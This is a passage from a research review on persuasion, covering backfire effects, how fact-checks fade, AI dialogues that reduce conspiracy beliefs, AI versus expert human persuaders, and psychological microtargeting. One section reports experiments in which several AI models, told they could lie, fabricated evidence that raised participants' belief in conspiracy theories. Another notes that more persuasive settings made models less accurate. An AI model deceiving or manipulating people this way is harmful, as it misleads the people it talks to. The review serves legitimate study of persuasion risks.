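Salvi and colleagues interpret the equal keeping rates as a sign that people were genuinely convinced, since those steered to a book valued it as much as those who chose more freely. Indifference would explain the result equally well, because most people in every group preferred the dollar. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone decide again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion group, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.

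The effect may be smaller for a car or a pension, where people have more reason to compare sources. A real seller could also have a larger effect than 39 points, because the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, while a seller would promote whichever product was easiest to sell to each customer.

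## Do people resist facts that contradict them?

The experiments on campaigns and advertising showed that one more message has little effect, but they give less evidence about why. A popular explanation is that people defend their beliefs, and that evidence against a belief can even strengthen it. If that were generally true, a persuader would gain little from knowing more or arguing better, because people would resist stronger evidence more strongly.

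### The backfire effect

The best-known evidence that people resist facts that contradict their beliefs comes from *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010). In 2005, 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock news story in which President Bush defended the invasion of Iraq and spoke of the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. A random subset read a version that also described an official report showing that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction before the invasion. All the students then said whether they agreed that Iraq had such weapons but hid or destroyed them just in time.

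Among the 97 students who were not conservatives, 22% agreed without the correction and 13% with it. Among the 33 conservatives, 32% agreed without the correction and 64% with it. Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect. They suggested that when people argue against unwelcome information, they think of more reasons for their own view and so become more convinced of it.

There were so few conservatives that the jump from 32% to 64% amounts to four or five students answering differently. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the Iraq experiment in 2006 with simpler wording, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe Iraq had the weapons. Correcting the claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue did backfire among conservatives, whose agreement rose from 36% to 67%. Correcting a claim that appealed to liberals, that Bush had banned stem cell research, persuaded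 centrists and conservatives but did not change liberals' views.

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) looked for the effect on a much larger scale, in five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues. No correction backfired, even on the polarised issues where people should be most likely to resist. An early draft that covered 36 issues had found a backfire on one, the Iraqi weapons, according to the journalism site Poynter (2016). Political loyalty made some difference. Corrections significantly improved accuracy on 96% of issues among moderates, 85% among liberals and 83% among conservatives, according to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018).

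Briony Swire-Thompson, Joseph DeGutis and David Lazer reviewed the research in *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (2020) and concluded that the effect is not robust. They attributed part of the confusion to unreliable measurement. Many studies asked a single question about each belief, and *Correcting vaccine misinformation* notes that researchers have linked single-question measures to reports of backfire. The experiment in that paper also tested a different version of the idea, that repeating a myth to debunk it makes it more familiar and so more believable, and did not reproduce the effect.

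Nyhan himself now calls backfire effects extremely rare in practice. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), he complains that journalists turned a result he found in two of five experiments into a general rule that facts make people more stubborn.

### Corrections fade, and attitudes barely follow

Even if people accept corrections, false beliefs can last for years. In a 2015 poll, 42% of Americans still believed that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Nyhan thinks such answers are mostly sincere, since paying people to answer correctly reduces errors on prominent issues only modestly. He argues that false beliefs last because corrections reach few of the people who hold them and their effects fade. Before the 2016 election, only 3% of Americans who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read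 the fact-check. People who do see a correction often return to the false belief, while politicians on their own side keep repeating it. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans believed that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 belief had returned to its earlier level.

Alexander Coppock and colleagues measured how the effects of fact-checks fade in eight experiments with 17,629 people during the 2020 US election. One week after people read a fact-check, 48.9% of its effect on their beliefs remained. The team first reported that half the effect remained after more than two weeks, but they withdrew this in *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* because their code had analysed the wrong survey wave. The corrected figure is 34.3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The correction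 on one of the six issues they followed for that long kept almost its full effect, while the other five had no detectable effect left.

In the same experiments, correcting a fact did little to change people's wider views. The fact-checks moved people's feelings toward the politicians and institutions concerned by 0.80 points, about a thirteenth of the effect on their factual beliefs. Swire, Berinsky and colleagues (2017), in *Processing political misinformation*, found something similar with statements Donald Trump made as a candidate. His supporters believed the false ones less after a correction, with no sign of backfire, but did not change how they planned to vote.

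Bartels's model of opinion would predict this for a figure as well known as Trump. Nyhan adds that people can accept a fact but reinterpret it, for example by blaming someone else. But many requests depend on one belief rather than a general attitude. An employee convinced that a message came from the finance director may pay the invoice without thinking any better of the director.

### Arguing with conspiracy theorists

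Most corrections in these studies were a paragraph or two, written for everyone. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested corrections tailored to each person. Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, then argued with each believer over three rounds, answering that person's evidence. Control participants chatted with it about an unrelated subject. The dialogues reduced belief by about 20% on average, and the effect remained two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false.

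The published analysis contained errors, and in 2026 *Science* issued an expression of concern, which Phelan summarises in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The researchers had not screened participants as the article described, and a mistake in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data. The number of believers with complete answers fell from 2,190 to 2,044, but the 20% reduction in belief and its persistence for two months remained. Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

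The effect could arise because people defer to a machine that seems neutral, enjoy a patient conversation, or give way under the length of the replies. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these explanations in *Just the Facts* by changing one feature of the dialogues at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 believers. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the dialogue, starting at about 81 on average.

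| Version of the dialogue | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment (GPT-4)** | |
| Standard dialogue | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep replies short | 13.8 |
| Researchers present the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |
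| **Second experiment (GPT-5.2)** | |
| Standard dialogue | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Only banning the model from using facts and arguments clearly weakened the effect. Under the ban, the model relied on stories, analogies and appeals to sympathy. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions, and lost about two thirds of its effect. Short replies halved the number of words and cut the number of claims by a third, with no sign of a weaker effect. Here, whether the evidence answers the believer's reasons seems to matter more than how much evidence there is. In political persuasion, however, a higher number of fact-checkable claims per conversation is associated with larger effects.

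The comparisons were too small to rule out moderate differences. Announcing the AI's aim, for example, could have reduced the effect by about 6 points, which is more than half of it, or increased it slightly. The ban removed sources and reasoning along with facts, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

Trust in AI has a modest effect. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, but those with low trust still shifted by about 11 points. Esther Boissin and colleagues, in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested 955 people and found similar reductions when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. Costello and colleagues infer that humans could do as well if they had comparable evidence to hand. In practice nobody does, because participants could name any theory and a human debunker knows the details of a few at most. An AI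 system can therefore have an advantage over any single person in knowledge rather than eloquence.

The approach also works on beliefs closely tied to people's identities. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* reports that the dialogues substantially reduced belief among 1,224 believers, and that participants who began with an unfavourable view of Jews came to see them more favourably. In *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026), researchers gave Republicans a large volume of accurate, balanced facts about American elections. Their confidence in elections rose and stayed higher, although earlier treatments, presumably with fewer facts, had failed.

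These results weaken the claim that people's minds can't be changed, but they do not show that a good argument can persuade anyone of anything. In the second experiment, 23% of those who had leaned toward their theory ended up leaning against it, compared with 1.5% in the control group, but average belief after the dialogue was still 66 out of 100. Belief fell by about 10 points more than in the control group among people who considered the theory very important to their worldview, and by about 15 points more among the others, though the gap between these two groups could be due to chance.

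### Arguing people into conspiracy theories

The debunking experiments did not test the more worrying case, in which the AI argues for a false theory. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested it in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), which reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. A model that was allowed to invent evidence then argued for or against the theory.

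In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with its safety training removed. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o complied just as readily, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. The conversations typically lasted five to six minutes. One participant began 49% sure that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour, and ended 99% sure after the model supplied fabricated evidence.

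Participants did not seem to notice which model was misleading them. They rated the two as about equally unbiased, and they rated the one promoting the theory as more informative, better argued and less adversarial. So people respond to whatever looks like evidence, and they cannot check it in the middle of a conversation. The truth did have one advantage, because arguing against a theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguing for it moved only 7% that far.

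The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It lowered belief about as much as before, by 11.0 points, but the amount it raised belief fell to 4.6 points. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model set out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to defend. When it did defend the theory, it still had some success, because true statements can mislead if the speaker selects them carefully and leaves out context, as the bookshop chatbot did in Salvi and colleagues' experiment.

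Newer models differed sharply when given permission to lie. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and argued against them, which lowered belief by 14.0 points. Developers can therefore build a model that resists such instructions, but this does not show a limit on how far people can be misled. The protection comes from the model's training and fails if someone undoes that training or if the model pursues aims of its own.

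People also varied in how far the models could move them. The estimated gap in belief between hearing a case for a theory and hearing a case against it was 17.5 points for the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 for the most movable quarter. Participants who trusted AI moved more, frequent users of AI moved less, and political views made no reliable difference. But all of them started undecided, and firm sceptics are probably harder to convince.

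The conversations also changed people's beliefs more than their willingness to express them publicly. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. When the models argued against a theory, the share of participants willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude, Grok and Gemini argued for a theory, the share rose by between 4 and 9 points, and each increase could be due to chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people take more care over claims that could embarrass them in public. This caution would be less of an obstacle to an agent seeking something in private, such as a payment or a password.

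After the conversations that promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that the AI might have lied, and a second chatbot, given the full transcript, rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Few people would get such a rebuttal in ordinary life, since readers of false articles rarely see the fact-check. For ethical reasons, the researchers corrected everyone they had misled straight away, so the experiments cannot show how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

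## How persuasive are AI systems, and has their effect levelled off?

The conspiracy experiments showed that a chatbot can move some beliefs by 10 or 20 points within minutes. To find out whether there is a ceiling, researchers have to compare many models, and skilled people, on the same task and see whether the effect levels off as the persuader improves. The first large comparison of models seemed to show that they were already close to their limit.

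### The apparent ceiling of 2024

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, tested 24 language models. The smallest had 70 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The largest were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the leading commercial models of early 2024. The developers keep the models' sizes secret, so the researchers assumed that each had 300 billion parameters. Every model wrote arguments of about 200 words on ten American policy questions, such as whether to abolish the electoral college. In April and May 2024, 25,982 Americans read either one argument, by a model or a person, or nothing, and then said how far they agreed with the policy.

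A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points on a 0–100 scale. Larger models did better, but models with only 7 to 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as the two leading ones. No model's messages were significantly more persuasive than those written by people.

*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the same study, fitted a logarithmic curve, which has no ceiling, although the paper described an "imminent ceiling" on the gains from making models larger. On the fitted curve, every tenfold increase in model size adds about 2.9 points. The curve looks flat on an ordinary chart because each step takes ten times as many parameters as the last.

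For the journal version they also tried curves that level out, and one of these fitted best, though not by much. It implied that a model ten times the size of the leading ones would gain less than 1 point, and one a hundred times the size about 1.25 points. Another curve, which fitted slightly worse, implied gains of perhaps 5 points. So the evidence for a ceiling depended partly on a choice between curves that fitted the existing models almost equally well.

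Larger models were more persuasive, but not because they wrote longer messages or used more emotional language. The researchers found no remaining advantage of size after adjusting for whether a model wrote coherent English, kept to the topic and argued for the side it was given. Small models often failed at this, while the leading ones already had perfect scores. If that explanation is right, the limit they found was on writing a competent 200-word argument. Bocconi University, where one of the researchers worked, announced that "the AI persuasion apocalypse may not be imminent", but they restricted their conclusion to single messages from models that nobody had trained to persuade.

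*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference in persuasiveness between AI and people (0.02 standard deviations). But results varied between studies far more than chance would explain, four of the seven tested only single messages, and the search for studies ended in May 2025. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither conversation nor tailoring made AI messages clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

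### Conversation, training and instructions

Hackenburg then helped lead the much larger experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which contradicted that last result. British adults rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The study collected 76,977 responses on 707 issues. The researchers changed one feature at a time to see what each contributed.

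| Change | Added effect (points) | Effect without it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| Ten times more computation in training (projected) | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Choosing replies by predicted effect, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
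| Choosing replies by predicted effect, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |

Larger models were still more persuasive, but size helped less than other changes. The two versions of GPT-4o differed mainly in their post-training, the training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. This difference increased persuasion by more than the researchers would expect from using a hundred times as much computation. Giving the model information about the participant added only about 0.4 points.

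The researchers also tried post-training models for persuasion. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no reliable difference. A second method worked better. They took 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far the participant's opinion had moved, and trained a separate model to predict the effect of a possible reply. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o many times its size. The largest gain from post-training was 51%.

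The commercial models gained much less from this method, possibly because their drafts were so similar that choosing among them made little difference. This is a kind of levelling off, but it may result from the method, which selected only among replies written under the same instructions.

Those instructions also mattered. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies. Telling the model to give facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Deep canvassing, which had worked well door-to-door in Miami, was less persuasive than that basic instruction, at least as these models carried it out.

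The more persuasive settings tended to make the models less accurate. The newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information and 78% of the time otherwise. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the experiments with several universities. Its paper *How do AI models persuade?* offers one explanation, that a model asked for more and more facts runs out of reliable ones. Falsehood itself did not seem to make models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

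Finally, they estimated how persuasive the best combination of model, training and instructions would be. They picked the combination using one part of the data and measured its effect in another, so that lucky results would not inflate the estimate. The effect was 15.9 points on average and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

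### Voters and campaign advertisements

People are easier to persuade on policy issues than in a presidential race. The Harris–Trump experiment described by Bailey and Torres was one of several that Lin, Rand and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the chatbot supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters by 1.5 points, less than half the shift the Harris chatbot produced among likely Trump voters. Before the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, the largest shift came among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics.

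The small American effect and the large effect on the ballot measure fit the pattern in the campaign studies, where opinions of famous candidates were the hardest to change. Canada and Poland fit it less well. Voters there also had party labels to go by, so party loyalty cannot be the only reason American voters were hard to persuade.

These experiments compared chatbots with advertisements only indirectly, using results from earlier studies. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared the two directly in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In August 2025, some participants watched a 30- to 60-second campaign video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. The video raised the share who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with four AI models raised it by 20.3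 points on average.

On a second issue, the minimum wage, the video failed to play, so Chen and colleagues relied on an earlier experiment, adjusting for differences between the samples. They estimated effects of 5.9 points for the advertisement and 13.6 for the chatbots. The chatbots had more time to persuade people, typically writing about 600 words over seven turns. The comparison therefore shows what a campaign could gain by replacing an advertisement with a conversation, if people agreed to have one, but not how their persuasive skill compares at equal length.

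In November 2025 Chen and colleagues tested newer models, which argued against whatever the participant believed. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted opinion by 16.7 points, GPT-5 by 14.5, Gemini 3 by 13.6 and Grok 4 by 10.7. Grok 4 came last in both rounds, although its developer had reported that it scored about twice as high as an earlier OpenAI model on a very difficult general exam. Together with the GPT-4o result, this suggests that a model's persuasiveness depends heavily on how its developer trained it and only loosely on its general ability.

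### Chatbots against skilled people

None of this shows how AI systems compare with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models against such people, who had strong reasons to try to persuade. In three studies, British participants rated one of ten policy statements, had a text conversation with an AI model or a human persuader, typically lasting 14 minutes, and rated the statement again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, all instructed to argue from information.

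| Human persuaders | Number | Background and preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Top tenth of 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Typically about 10,000 career conversations; a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Semi-finalists or better in major international competitions; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
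| Coached elite debaters | 43 | The same debaters after 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

These figures put the AI's own effect at about 13 points, and an analysis of the first two studies alone puts it at 13.9. The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from a comparison within the study that included them. The same kind of comparison gives a lead of 6.0 points over the uncoached debaters.

The debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen which issues everyone would argue. They competed for a top prize of £1,000 and earned more for each conversation the closer they came to the AI's effect. Among participants who had opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect for each persuader in the first two studies, and the best one, a coached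 debater, was 4 points behind the AI.

Coaching gave the debaters an unusually good chance to learn. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their estimated gain in persuasiveness was about 1 point, which could be due to chance.

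Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies made far more difference. The debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken 95 seconds over it, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. In the second study, the researchers also tested a version of the AI that sent replies of about 55 words after about 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than 2 points either way.

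In text conversations, the AI systems were more persuasive than the people in these studies because they wrote faster and at greater length, not because they had better judgement about what to say. The interface may have exaggerated this advantage, since the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while the other person was replying. People with prepared paragraphs might have closed part of the gap, though nobody has tested this. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that experienced politicians, negotiators and salespeople might do better than debaters, as might a friend the listener already trusts.

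### Does the number of claims explain it?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI is more persuasive because it can make more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, a logarithmic curve based on claim density, the number of these claims per conversation, accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect.

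Going from 12 claims to 37 came with a gain of 4.2 points. On a logarithmic curve, another 4.2 points would require tripling the number again, to about 114 claims. The unrestricted AI was already writing about 1,900 words per conversation, so at the same number of words per claim it would need nearly 6,000, which would take a typical reader about 25 minutes. Readers might lose patience long before the AI ran out of claims to make.

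The evidence that the claims persuade people is weaker than the 89% suggests. The restriction changed message length, speed and the number of claims at once, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The coached debaters' 54% increase amounted to about 1.6 extra claims, which implies they made fewer than five per conversation. The restricted AI made more than twice as many in messages of similar length but was no more persuasive.

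Chen and colleagues tested the same instruction to argue from information and found no overall benefit. The instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Conversations with more sources and numbers did not shift opinion more. Those in which the chatbot suggested taking some action did, but this is only a correlation, and chatbots may suggest action mainly to people who are already being persuaded. In the conspiracy dialogues, too, shorter replies with fewer claims worked about as well as longer ones. Facts clearly help, since models lose much of their effect without them, but the number of claims is probably a rough measure of how much the listener hears that is new and relevant.

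In the expert study, inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that their partner had made things up.

### How long the effects last

Most of the effect fades within a month. In the *Levers* experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained at that point, and *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third remained in the American election experiment.

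In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants in the expert studies, and 2,782 of them rated the same statements again, a median of ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (margin of error 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points.

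The 14% that remained is small, but it is more than we would expect from the early fading. If about 40% of the effect remained after each month, practically nothing would be left after ten. The comparison is rough because the experiments and models differ, but opinions seem to drift back quickly at first and then much more slowly. As in the three towns example, the average of 1.9 points could also come from lasting changes in a few people. About 1 person in 26 would be enough if each had stayed 50 points from where they began.

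How quickly persuasion fades also varies with the subject. The reduction in conspiracy beliefs showed no sign of fading over two months, perhaps because people seldom hear anything new about subjects like the moon landing, while they hear about the cost of the health service every week. All these results come from one or two conversations, so they do not show what would happen if the persuader came back every month.

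### What has levelled off

Making models larger has become an expensive way to make them more persuasive. This supports one of the optimists' claims, that persuasiveness does not rise in proportion to a model's size.

The immediate effect of one text conversation about policy has also stayed within a fairly narrow range. In the *Levers* experiments, the best ordinary model of spring 2025 moved opinion by 11.8 points, and the best combination of methods was estimated to move it by 15.9. In the expert studies, which ended in May 2026, much newer models with no training for persuasion reached about 13. The studies used different issues and control groups, which could hide a modest improvement, but there is no sign of rapid growth. Nobody has published a comparable test of a leading model trained intensively to persuade, so the range may reflect what developers have tried rather than a limit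 on persuasion.

This plateau, if it is one, is above the human level. The optimists' argument depends on skilled people being near the limit, but every group of people in the expert studies was much less persuasive than the AI. The debaters may instead have been near the limit of how persuasive a person can be at a keyboard in 14 minutes.

Measuring belief as a percentage can make progress in persuasion seem to level off when it hasn't. Suppose a participant is 50% sure of a claim. A persuader who doubles the odds she gives it moves her to 67%. A second who doubles them twice moves her to 80%, a third who doubles them three times to 89%, and a fourth who doubles them four times to 94%. Each persuader achieves twice the odds of the one before, but the gains shrink from 17 percentage points to 13, 9 and 5.

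The upper limit of the response scale does not explain most of the flattening in the experiments, because researchers picked issues on which average opinion was near the middle. It does affect results for people who already lean the persuader's way. In the expert studies, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who began fairly opposed and 3.7 among those who began fairly favourable, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the second group may have had less room to move. Once a participant has reached 100, the scale can't record any further persuasion, even if the next argument would have turned mild agreement into a conviction strong enough to act on.

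## Does knowing the target make persuasion stronger?

The AI systems in the expert studies beat skilled people largely because they could supply more information about the subject. Knowing the listener may be a separate advantage. Personalization means fitting a message to what the persuader knows about the listener, and psychological targeting is personalization based on personality traits or emotional weaknesses. If personalization works well, the average effects of generic messages understate how much an agent could influence someone it has studied.

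Tailoring helps only when different people respond best to different messages. Suppose a charity has two leaflets, and leaflet A raises everyone's support by 6 points while leaflet B raises it by 4. The charity should send everyone A, and knowing more about the recipients gains it nothing. Now suppose half the recipients live in towns and half in the country, and A raises support by 8 points among town dwellers and 4 among country people, while B does the reverse. Sending everyone the same leaflet raises support by 6 points on average, and sending each group the leaflet that works better for it raises support by 8, so tailoring adds 2 points. Many studies have compared tailored messages with something weaker than the best single message, which makes tailoring look better than it is.

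### What Cambridge Analytica could do

Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked on American elections, made psychological targeting famous. According to *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, its chief executive, Alexander Nix, promoted its supposed success at getting voters to switch candidates by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, described the firm's method in *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019). Researchers at Cambridge University had written an algorithm that predicted people's personalities from the public Facebook pages they "liked". They argued that, given enough likes, its predictions could be more accurate than those of a person's friends or even spouse. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, who worked in the university's psychology department, ran a survey app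 for the firm. Between 250,000 and 270,000 Americans answered its questions for a few dollars and gave it access to their Facebook data. Kogan trained an algorithm to predict their answers from their likes, then used it to score their Facebook friends, who had never taken the survey. The app collected data on 50 to 65 million of these friends, and the firm helped match the scores to voter records.

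Half of the participants at first refused to share their data. The app then promised not to collect their names or other identifying information, but it collected their Facebook user IDs. The firm never answered the FTC's complaint, so the commission treated the allegations as fact, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Opinion Holds False Express Privacy Claims are Material*.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, went through 700 terabytes of the firm's material. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) described a much less impressive operation than the one Nix advertised. The regulator thought the firm was probably exaggerating when it claimed to hold over 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million American adults. The firm's analysts mostly used free, standard software. Their models had some success in predicting the traits of people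 in the training data, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some staff doubted the predictions and worried about what their bosses were telling the public.

The ICO could not establish whether Kogan's data had shaped any particular campaign's advertising. It ruled out the data's use in the Brexit referendum, because the data covered American voters. It investigated how the firm handled data, and did not measure whether the firm's advertisements changed votes. The affair shows how easily a firm could collect personal data on millions of people, but it provides almost no evidence about persuasion.

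### Advertisements matched to personality

Better evidence comes from real campaigns. For *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) reached more than 3.7 million people with Facebook ads. Facebook did not let advertisers target people by personality, so the researchers used likes as a stand-in. For example, people who liked the science fiction series *Stargate* tended to be introverted.

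The first experiment used advertisements for a beauty retailer, some written for extraverted women and some for introverted women, and both audiences saw both kinds. The second used the same design for a crossword app, with advertisements written for people high or low in openness, a preference for novelty over convention.

| Audience | Buyers or installers per 100,000, matched advertisement | Per 100,000, mismatched advertisement |
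|---|---|---|
| Introverts (beauty retailer) | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverts (beauty retailer) | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Low openness (crossword app) | 956 | 415 |
| High openness (crossword app) | 478 | 537 |

Women who saw a matched beauty advertisement were 54% more likely to buy something than those who saw a mismatched one, or about one extra purchase for every 19,000 people reached. But a retailer that knew nothing about its customers could show everyone the advertisement written for introverts, which did better overall. On these figures, about 13.6 in 100,000 people would then have bought something, compared with 15.1 under matching. Matching would therefore have raised purchases by 11%, a difference that could be due to chance. For the crossword app, the advertisement written for people low in openness did at least as well as the other with both audiences, so showing it to everyone would have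 beaten matching.

The third experiment promoted a puzzle game to players of similar games, who tended to be introverted. Matz and colleagues replaced the company's action-packed slogan with an invitation to wind down after a hard day, and installations rose from 324 to 374 per 100,000 people. Knowing the audience's personality helped them write a better advertisement. Their further analyses suggest that the new slogan did not simply appeal more to everybody.

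Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected that Facebook had not assigned the advertisements at random. Its system shows each advertisement to the users predicted to respond, so two advertisements aimed at the same audience can reach different kinds of people. The advertisements did reach unequal numbers of people. Among those low in openness, 18,210 saw the matched crossword advertisement and only 8,926 saw the mismatched one. In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues accept that such systems can undermine field studies, but argue that they are very unlikely to explain this pattern of results. They may be right about the large gaps in the table, but uneven delivery could much more easily produce a gain as small as 11%.

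### Tailored political messages

Survey experiments avoid the delivery problem because researchers randomly assign which message each person sees. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write messages for readers with particular political and demographic attributes. The messages changed opinions, but those tailored to a reader's real attributes were no more persuasive than the best untailored message.

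Argyle and colleagues got the same result in May 2024 with about 3,700 Americans, who read or discussed arguments against their own views on immigration or on teachers' politics in the classroom. Messages moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points whether or not GPT-4 had tailored them to the participant's traits and beliefs. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about 1.5 points between tailored and untailored messages.

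The strongest evidence in favour of tailoring comes from an earlier experiment by two of the bookshop researchers. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate subjects such as school uniforms by text for ten minutes, against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents were told the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The odds that participants would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher against GPT-4 with these facts than against a human without them. GPT-4 without the facts had a 22% advantage over the human, which could be chance, so the facts themselves raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%. Human debaters did no better with the facts than without them.

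*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested three ways of using personal information. The researchers put each participant's initial opinion, and the participant's written reasons for it, into the model's instructions. They also trained models on conversations that came with these details and nine more facts, such as ideology and trust in AI. Finally, they gave the same details to a separate model that chose among possible replies. None of these methods increased persuasion by more than 1 point.

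| Study | What the persuader knew | Gain from tailoring |
|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, beauty retailer | Extraversion, inferred from a Facebook like | 54% more purchases than with mismatched advertisements; about 11% more than with the better single advertisement |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Political and demographic attributes | None detected over the best untailored message |
| Argyle and colleagues | Personal traits and beliefs | None detected, on effects of 2.5 to 4 points |
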